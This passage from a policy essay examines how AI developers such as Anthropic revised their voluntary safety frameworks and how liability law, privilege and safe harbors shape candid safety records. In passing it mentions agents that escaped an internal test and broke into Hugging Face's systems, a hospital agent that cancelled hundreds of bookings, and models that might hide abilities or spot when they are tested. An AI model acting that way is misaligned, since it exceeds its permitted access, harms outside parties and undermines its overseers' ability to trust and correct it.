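Anthropic has explained its revisions in more detail than most companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of this kind, and early versions were precise enough for Anthropic to identify its own violations. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and extended the interval between tests from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026).

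Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, still contained the original commitment to pause, although a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment in February 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | The general commitment to pause ends; Anthropic will publish regular reports on risk and a list of safety goals |
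| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The trust that oversees Anthropic's mission can request outside reviews of the risk reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | A narrower research threshold; at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, receive unredacted risk reports |

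Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic moved protection against theft by foreign governments into the second group. It promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also promises to match competitors' safety measures if all of them can make such an argument.

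Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. It had found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

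Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, gives a fourth reason in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the old policy would then have required Anthropic to slow down or stop. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below those thresholds. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

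For example, on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of junior researchers. It admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

The promises in Anthropic's policy became weaker, but some definitions became more exact. In version 3.0, the research threshold was a model that could "compress" two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that steady overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been slower without AI.

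A goal can also be precise without being binding. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for getting around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons by 1 January 2027. The method had to find weaknesses at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met this goal on 6 October. Missing the goal would not have broken a commitment, but outsiders would have known about it. Anthropic does, however, judge the results itself.

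### A separate document for the law

Anthropic now has one document for legal compliance and another for its voluntary policy. In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 came into force, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that statute and other legal requirements. Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where that differed from the law. The current policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves statutory definitions to the compliance documents.

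This arrangement probably reduces Anthropic's exposure to fines, because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under that law. If Anthropic misses a goal that appears only in its voluntary documents, the attorney general would have a harder case. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks whether Anthropic made its safety goals non-binding to avoid violating SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He offers no evidence that it did, and Anthropic explains the choice by saying that goals should be ambitious but achievable.

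Keeping voluntary commitments separate from the compliance framework makes it harder for the law to hold companies to their promises. When Anthropic announced the framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments could not be "abandoned quietly". Two months later it gave up its commitment to pause, which was in the document it had described as voluntary. It did so openly and explained the decision at length.

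The legal document, however, was broader than the voluntary policy in some respects. As announced in December, it covered hacking and nuclear and radiological threats. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped nuclear and radiological risks, and its references to hacking, without explaining why. A legal duty may therefore have kept those subjects in a published framework. Neither document's label would stop a plaintiff in a negligence case from using it.

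### Other reasons to be vague

A company might choose loose wording because it does not know enough to be exact. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, even after a randomised trial, it lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in that position would struggle to write a threshold precise enough for a test to show whether it had been crossed.

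Uncertainty about measurement explains imprecise thresholds better than it explains imprecise promises. A company that cannot measure a model's ability to help build a weapon can still promise to hire outside testers or to tell the police about a threat. Measurement problems therefore do little to explain why xAI changed "would" to "may" in such commitments.

Competition better explains the weaker promises. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that pauses loses customers and researchers to its rivals whether or not anyone could sue it for continuing. Several frameworks also measure risk against what competitors have released. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely"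 make an attack possible. Stelling and colleagues warn that such standards could fall across the industry, because each company that lowers its safeguards lowers the baseline for the others.

When crossing a threshold triggers expensive steps, a company has a reason to write the threshold ambiguously, or to remove it if its next model will cross it. Karnofsky describes a related incentive at Anthropic, where the old policy would have cost so much that the company had a reason to read ambiguous test results favourably. Grok 4's results fit this explanation for xAI's deletion of its thresholds, although xAI did not say why it deleted them.

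Fear of litigation is difficult to separate from these causes, because they all encourage the same wording. None of the reasons Anthropic and Karnofsky give for the rewrite is about lawsuits, but this is only weak evidence that fear of litigation played no part, since a company that softened a promise on legal advice would be unwise to publish the advice.

In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied, the best commitments on information security scored 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse. If fear of litigation were the main cause of vagueness, security should be among the vaguest subjects, because the SEC sued SolarWinds over specific claims about passwords and access controls. Companies may be more exact about security because that field has established standards to copy. However, these scores combine the best provisions from all twelve companies, so they are better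 evidence of what a company can write than of what a typical company writes.

### The long risk reports of 2026

Anthropic now describes its models' dangers in great detail. Its first risk report under the new policy, published in February 2026, was 104 pages long, according to thezvi. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on just one danger, that models might act against people's wishes in high-stakes settings.

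That report contains much that a cautious lawyer might want to delete. Anthropic lists reasons its assessment could be wrong, including that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and may recognise more often than it thinks when they are being tested. It also judges that its measures are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe hidden flaws that affected all its behaviour, although it considers such flaws very unlikely.

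These reports are hard to reconcile with the claim that liability makes AI companies write less. They fit better with the narrower claim that companies avoid firm promises while describing risks at length. A detailed description of a risk can be evidence that harm was foreseeable, but it isn't a promise the company can break. Anthropic does promise to keep its practices in line with the safeguards the reports describe or to report any notable changes, which leaves it room to depart from those safeguards.

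Other pressures help explain the length. Williams and Freund think the information in the reports is broadly what California and the EU already expect developers to send to regulators. They add that no other leading AI company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic redacts the public versions, although it now has to disclose where it has removed something. One company's reports are also weak evidence of whether its competitors write as much.

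Karnofsky argues that weaker promises make candour easier, because Anthropic's staff have less reason to avoid a finding of high risk if it no longer forces the company to stop. A change to Anthropic's stock market filing in November offers a first test. The company had written that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI research, and changed this to "has met", according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report that cites the research administration organisation CASRAI. The change was in place by 10 November, about a week before the share sale.

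Anthropic announced at a commercially awkward moment that it had crossed one of its most serious thresholds, as Karnofsky's argument predicts. But securities law, as the Ninth Circuit applied it to Facebook's risk warnings, also gave Anthropic a reason to disclose this, so fear of liability probably made the filing more precise.

### What outsiders and staff lose

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a specific promise. xAI had committed to publishing its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them, so anyone could see that it had broken that commitment. If xAI had promised only to publish results "as appropriate", critics would have had no standard to check its conduct against.

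The industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's policy have a similar weakness. They call for a "strong argument" that a model will not cause a catastrophe, but thezvi objects that each company would presumably decide whether its own argument was strong. Someone who trusts Anthropic to judge this may not trust its competitors to do the same. Anthropic partly agrees, and says the best solution would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

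Loosening a promise also hurts people who relied on the firmer version. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant says Anthropic employees repeatedly told him the policy was an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Karnofsky replies in his own account that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise to pause has no obvious legal claim and cannot easily recover the years spent there. Williams and Freund still think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it would not follow.

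Inside a company, vague wording can leave employees working towards different goals. Before Anthropic's security standard took effect in 2025, staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought the company had to stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought the standard didn't cover such employees. Karnofsky considers the broader goal unrealistic in the time available and thinks Anthropic probably met the narrower one without some of its most demanding controls. The May 2025 revision settled the question by excluding sophisticated insiders.

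Vague rules also make it harder for employees to object. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. An engineer who believes that a model has crossed a numerical limit can point to the test result. But if the rule requires a "strong" argument for releasing the model, an engineer who finds the argument weak can only disagree with the chief executive, who makes the final decision together with the officer responsible for the policy.

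## Legal protections for candid records

If fear of litigation makes companies put less in writing, legislators and judges could reduce the legal risk of keeping candid records. US law already has four kinds of protection, which cover different things.

| Protection | What it shields | What a plaintiff can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A communication, from discovery | Prove the underlying facts in other ways | An email asking the company's lawyer for advice |
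| Confidentiality | A record, from the public | Obtain the record in discovery | Incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| Limit on use in evidence | A record or action, from the jury | Read about it before trial, and sometimes use it for another purpose | Repairs after an accident, under Rule 407 |
| Safe harbor | Conduct, from some or all liability | Sue over conduct that fails the conditions | A developer that passes an approved audit |

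Only a safe harbor can defeat a claim when the plaintiff has plenty of other evidence. It can also protect a company that kept poor records, unless the safe harbor requires good records.

### Privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees who speak to their company's lawyers, but held that it does not cover the facts they discuss. An engineer who tells a company lawyer that a model failed a safety test can keep the conversation private, but must still answer truthfully if a plaintiff's lawyer asks her under oath whether the model failed.

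The work product doctrine covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege because an opponent who badly needs the material and cannot get it elsewhere may still obtain it.

Routine safety documents usually fall outside both protections. Engineers test a model to decide whether to release it, and copying a lawyer on the email does not change that purpose. An analysis of why something failed may not qualify either. According to National Law Review, courts consider whether the company had hired a lawyer, whether the lawyer took part in the analysis, and whether the company writes such analyses routinely. A company that investigates every failure therefore has a weaker claim than one that investigates only when it expects a lawsuit.

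Capital One, an American bank, learned this after a 2019 data breach exposed the details of 106 million applicants. It already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to investigate any breach. Four days after hiring the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, it signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same work at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise first. The report later went to about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant.

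In June 2020, customers suing Capital One won access to Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, in the Eastern District of Virginia. Judge Anthony Trenga agreed that the bank expected litigation when Mandiant began work. But the bank also had to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if litigation had been unlikely. It failed to do so, in part because its agreements with Mandiant from before and after the breach described identical services. Capital One had also paid for the earlier agreement from a budget for "business critical" expenses.

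The bank objected that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping an investigator on call. Trenga answered that companies could protect a report by using a different firm, a separate team or a different scope of work. A company that follows this advice may pay for two investigations and keep the more candid one from the people who have to repair the system, as the interview study of data breaches found. Privilege is therefore a poor way to encourage useful safety records, because a company risks losing it by using the record in its ordinary work.

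### The self-critical analysis privilege

Some courts have tried to protect candid safety reviews directly. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington, DC, refused to give a malpractice plaintiff the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff had reviewed patients' care. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995), the court reasoned that doctors would not criticise colleagues frankly if a patient's lawyer could later use their words. Most states have since passed laws that protect such medical reviews.

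Companies in other industries had much less success asking for the same "self-critical analysis" privilege. Kevin Dowling, first mate of a Hawaiian cruise ship, injured his back in 1988 when he slipped on deck. He blamed oil from a leaking fitting and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The trial court let the company withhold most of them, and a jury found that the company had not been negligent.

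In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit granted Dowling a new trial and access to the safety meeting minutes. Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall wrote that companies would "rarely, if ever" stop routine safety reviews because an opponent might read them. She reasoned that companies conduct these reviews to prevent accidents that lead to lawsuits and to protect a reputation that attracts customers and staff. She pointed out that carmakers had kept testing their cars after the Ford Pinto verdict. She also doubted that these reviews were usually secret, since there is little point in collecting information about hazards on a ship and hiding it from the crew.

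Hall also considered what injured people would lose if manufacturers could withhold safety reviews. These reviews can show whether a company knew about a hazard, thought it dangerous and assigned anyone to fix it. Without them, plaintiffs would struggle to prove the state of mind that punitive damages require.

A federal court in South Carolina used her reasoning in *In Re Air Crash at Charlotte, Nc on July 2, 1994* (1995), where USAir wanted to withhold 62 documents. Judge Joseph Anderson found that attorney-client privilege or work product protection covered 56 of them. For the other six, which included safety audits, USAir claimed only a self-critical analysis privilege, and he ordered the airline to hand them over. He thought that showing audits to competitors would deter airlines from writing them, but that limited use in a lawsuit probably would not.

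In *Dowling*, the Ninth Circuit disputed the claim that liability silences companies, but it had no data on how companies behave. Judge Hall called it "perverse" to assume that fear of hypothetical lawsuits would inhibit the candid assessments needed to prevent accidents, yet some General Motors employees avoided taking notes at safety meetings. Her argument therefore gives more reason to expect that companies will keep holding safety reviews than that they will record them frankly.

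She was more sympathetic to protecting investigations after an accident, when a lawsuit is a real prospect and more likely to discourage frank analysis of the cause. But her court still has not adopted the privilege for them. AI companies are unlikely to do better in California's state courts. A state appeal court rejected the privilege in 1996 because only the state's legislature can create new ones.

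### NASA's aviation reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a Virginia mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes the reports and warns the industry about hazards. It has received more than two million reports.

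A pilot who reports can avoid an FAA fine or suspension only if:

- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident;
- it did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA also cannot use the report as evidence against the pilot, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It can still use other evidence, such as radar data, to find a violation and put it on the pilot's record. The arrangement does not reduce passengers' right to sue an airline.

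The volume of reports is good evidence that pilots trust the system, but much weaker evidence that it prevents accidents. Voluntary reports do not measure how often an error occurs, and aviation became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. NASA's system also mostly protects individual pilots from a regulator, whereas AI companies worry more about lawsuits against the company. Medicine is the best comparison for those lawsuits.

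### Hospitals that admit mistakes

In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients when its care had injured them. It investigated each case and, if it found itself at fault, apologised and offered compensation. If it thought the care had been reasonable, it explained why and defended itself in court. The programme was fully in place by 2003.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compares the two periods using records from 1995 to 2007.

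| Monthly average per 100,000 patient encounters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims for compensation | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |

The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the cost of liability fell by more than half. The hospital achieved this when Michigan had no apology law to keep its apologies out of court.

The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years, so the programme may explain only part of the improvement. The hospital system also insured itself and employed its own doctors, which made it easier to admit fault and pay quickly. The study measured claims, not injuries. A 2018 study led by Kachalia compared Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with hospitals that did not. Some of the adopting hospitals had fewer new claims and lower legal costs than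 their earlier trends predicted, and none did worse. This modestly supports the Michigan result and is fairly good evidence that admitting mistakes doesn't cause a surge in lawsuits.

Apology laws are meant to achieve the same benefit with less effort. Most states have one, and it typically stops a patient from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested these laws in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), using a national insurer's records for about 90% of the doctors in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, and had no substantial effect for surgeons.

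The researchers suggest that an apology can alert a patient to a mistake she had not noticed. The law keeps the doctor's words from the jury, but the patient now knows to hire a lawyer, who can find other evidence. Surgical errors are often obvious anyway, which would explain why surgeons saw little change.

The two results are compatible because Michigan offered injured patients money along with an explanation, whereas an apology law offers them nothing. An AI company that discloses a failure and compensates the victims may therefore fare better than one that relies on a rule of evidence to protect its disclosure and waits to be sued. The comparison is limited because a hospital deals with one patient at a time, while a single AI incident could injure thousands of people who have no relationship with the developer.

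### Environmental audits

Oregon passed the first law protecting companies' environmental audits in 1993, and more than 20 states followed. Some created a privilege that kept audits out of court. Others gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they found, reported and fixed.

The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers in 1998 and found no sign that companies in states with these laws audited themselves more. This supports *Dowling*, since companies apparently had enough reason to audit without protection.

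Immunity may do more to encourage reporting. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed a privilege for audits but reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. They must generally report within 21 days and correct the problem within 60. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify, and the EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that companies were more likely to report themselves if state law gave them immunity, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Leniency seems to work better when companies have reason to fear being caught.

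Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the violations companies chose to disclose to the EPA tended to be less serious than those its inspectors detected, and that many were paperwork failures. An AI reporting scheme could likewise fill up with trivial incidents that no plaintiff would have sued over.

### Dean Ball's certified safe harbor

The best-known proposal for AI would protect conduct. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that lawsuits are a bad way to govern the development of advanced models. Juries without technical knowledge would write the first standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Victims receive only about half of what defendants pay in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. The United States also does not hold a telephone company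 liable when a customer uses its network for fraud.

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, which would audit the developer every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm that users caused by misusing its models. The protection would end if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

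The safe harbor would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. If an agent escaped during an internal test and broke into someone else's system, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the victim could still sue. Most of the incidents that have caused legal trouble in 2026 would therefore not be covered.

The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks because an AI model can supply the fraudster's plan and script as well as carry the call. Developers can also train a model to refuse and can watch for misuse, so courts can examine those precautions.

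### SB 813 and its relatives

California's SB 813 originally closely resembled this proposal. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. Legislators removed nearly all of the legal protection before it became law.

| Version of SB 813 | What certification did for a developer that someone sued |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeated claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
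| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Created a presumption of due care, which the plaintiff could rebut |
| January 2026 | No protection appears in the Senate's summary |
| Signed September 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) includes the objection that the bill's first version would have left some victims without compensation. In the committee's example, a company notices serious problems with certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The family could have sued neither the company nor the developer, because neither had intended the death.

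The committee also feared that a certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certifier required. Worse, a company that used the software would have a reason "not to examine the potential dangers" of it, since only intentional misconduct would end the protection. This could undermine the safe harbor's purpose of encouraging openness.

Its third concern was that certifiers competing for clients would relax their standards. Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier. Ball answers that developers would avoid a lax certifier, because every developer it had certified would lose protection if the government revoked its licence for negligence. The threat may not be credible, because a government might hesitate to strip several careful companies of protection over one bad client, especially if they were among the largest in the industry.

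By January 2026, an industry group was complaining that California's SB 813 lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Little of the bill remains in the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which makes audits voluntary and gives the state until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an approved auditor. Auditors may take payment from the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

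The final rule on evidence resembles what courts already do. In a discussion on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, one commenter points out that a defendant can already argue that it followed industry standards, and a jury can disagree. He asks why companies with a financial interest should get to settle the question themselves. Earlier in the discussion, Ball argued that research casts serious doubt on whether tort liability makes companies take precautions at all. If Ball is right, a safe harbor would reduce safety less than its critics fear, though victims would still lose compensation.

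Other states have been cautious too. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026). Connecticut approved a pilot programme with up to five verifiers, and Fathom says companies that pass will gain "evidentiary support" in civil suits.

Illinois considered much more generous liability protection. Under Senate Bill 3444, a developer would not have been liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused over $1 billion in property damage, provided it had not acted intentionally or recklessly. It would also have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model, according to *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (PPC Land, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the approach "pretty indefensible" in an interview for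 *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI had endorsed it but told the state Senate in May that it did not support the safe harbor, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Instead, Illinois later enacted SB 315, which requires audits.

SB 3444 would have done little to encourage candour. It required a developer to publish documents but, as Munis reports, included no means of enforcing the safety plan. A developer with a vague protocol could have received the same protection as one with an exact protocol.

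### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) covers almost the same disasters but takes almost the opposite approach. This model bill, from a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes caused by their most powerful models. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

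Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model was defective, so a memo showing that engineers had foreseen the danger would add little to a claim for compensation. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, so logs and test results would remain important.

Candid records could still hurt a developer in court under strict liability. The Future of Life Institute would leave negligence and product liability claims in place, so a memo could still support punitive damages, and it would matter as much as before in cases below the catastrophe threshold. Strict liability also deters a developer only up to what it can pay. If a disaster cost far more than the developer's assets and insurance, the developer would have no incentive to prevent the excess.

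### Comparing the designs

The comparison of these rules below uses the earlier example, in which documentation lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The chances of liability are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Legal rule | Chance of liability, nothing written | Chance of liability, risk documented | Expected liability, nothing written | Expected liability, risk documented |
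|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 30% | 70% | $6 million | $7 million |
| Jury cannot see the candid analysis but can see the facts | 30% | 50% | $6 million | $5 million |
| Safe harbor that only recklessness ends | 2% | 10% | $0.4 million | $1 million |
| Strict liability | 100% | 100% | $20 million | $10 million |

The safe harbor reduces the company's costs the most, but staying silent is still cheaper because a written warning remains the best evidence of recklessness. The company also has little reason to reduce the danger. If it documented the risk and then halved it again, outsiders would avoid $5 million in expected losses, but the company would save only $500,000. A certifier could correct this by requiring thorough records and further safeguards, so the safe harbor depends heavily on the certifier's independence.

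Strict liability encourages companies both to write candid risk analysis and to take care, because they bear the whole loss. If legislators will not adopt it, the most promising alternative is a narrow limit on the use of candid analysis as evidence. In the example, this limit makes the analysis worth writing and still leaves victims with a claim.

Congress has already written such a rule for cybersecurity. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) keeps companies' reports to the federal cybersecurity agency, and any documents created solely to prepare them, out of discovery and evidence. Everything else remains available to plaintiffs. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois keep AI developers' incident reports confidential but give them no equivalent protection in court. A state legislature could add that protection, and federal courts would normally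 apply the state's privilege to claims under state law.

At the hospital whose appointment agent cancelled 40 bookings in March and 300 in June, this rule would protect the engineers' report to the agency on why the March failure happened and what might go wrong next. The injured patient could still use the logs to prove that the hospital had notice, and could question its managers under oath about what they knew. The aviation and environmental schemes suggest further conditions: a short deadline, no protection for deliberate violations, and loss of protection if the company does not fix the problem. In line with *Dowling*, the rule would not cover ordinary safety tests, risk thresholds or authority limits, because companies need them to run their systems anyway.

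Companies would probably try to claim protection for records that an AI law was not meant to cover. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send safety analyses to special organisations and keep them out of court, but patients' medical records remain available. A Florida hospital argued that the law also covered incident reports that the state required it to keep, but the Florida Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2017. An AI law would need an equally firm rule that a company cannot protect a log or test result by attaching it to a report.

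The anonymity that helps NASA win pilots' trust would also be hard to give AI developers. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only about a dozen leading developers, and readers could tell who wrote a report of some 700 agents breaking into Hugging Face even with every name removed.

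## Whether voluntary self-governance reduces harm

Shielding candid records from lawsuits would remove some legal pressure on AI companies and leave the public relying more on the companies' own safety rules. How much the public would lose depends on whether those rules reduce harm, and whether they would still do so without outside pressure.

### What would answer the question

To measure whether voluntary rules reduce harm, a researcher has to count injuries, losses or pollution and compare them with what would have happened without the rules. Kept promises and published reports are not enough evidence, because a company can promise only what it already planned to do, and it can publish long reports about risk without changing anything.

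Outside pressure complicates the comparison. The invented figures below show serious accidents per year in four groups of otherwise identical companies.

| | No outside pressure | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No voluntary rules | 10 | 6 |
| Voluntary rules | 9 | 3 |

Voluntary rules prevent three accidents a year when companies face outside pressure, but only one when they don't. A researcher who studied only companies under pressure would correctly find that self-governance halves their accidents, but would be wrong to expect the same result without that pressure.

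Nearly all the evidence comes from companies under some pressure, because even a company that has never been sued knows it could be. There are also only about a dozen leading AI developers, too few for a good statistical comparison. Counting incidents doesn't help much, since a company that looks for and reports its failures will seem more dangerous than one that does neither. Better evidence comes from the chemical industry, which has thousands of plants and is legally required to report what they release.

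### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Five years later the industry's main American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Members adopted more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. They chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the programme did not require outside checks. One of the association's board members said the approach relied on persuasion and had no means of enforcement.

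In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each toxic chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies with relatively dirty plants were more likely to be members of the program. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Neither test found that members improved faster, though the stricter one relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss a real effect.

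Companies chose whether to join, which makes these results hard to interpret. Some might have joined for help because they expected trouble cutting their pollution, and others for credit because they already planned to cut it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. This gives Dow more reason to join, but it should not directly change pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana differs from that at similar plants, membership is a more likely cause. The method fails if companies carry cleaner technology from one plant to another.

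Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so this increase would cancel roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no reduction on average. It found a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution relative to plant size, but only in some versions of the analysis.

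The draft also shows how raw figures can mislead. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% among non-members. A member could have cited this as proof that the programme worked, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared similar plants.

Membership may have increased pollution by reducing the pressure on members. King and Lenox argue that a shared code makes companies look alike to outsiders, and that a member accused of environmental damage could cite its participation as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. Safety paperwork that helps a company in court could therefore make the company less careful if courts accept it without examining what the company did.

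The same two economists reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 per 100, or about 15% on the same baseline. Both estimates favour the programme, but the first is more than four times the second, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

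Pollution and accidents may differ because they harm different people. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, and do so slowly. If so, self-governance works best on dangers that would hurt the company itself. An AI developer, for example, has more reason of its own to stop a model from sabotaging its servers than to stop one from helping a stranger commit fraud.

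Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) point out that research on other voluntary pollution schemes is just as divided. Economists have reached opposite conclusions even about one scheme, the Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995.

Responsible Care has changed since 2001, the last year these studies cover. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that the programme began requiring independent certification of every participant in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

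### The nuclear operators' institute

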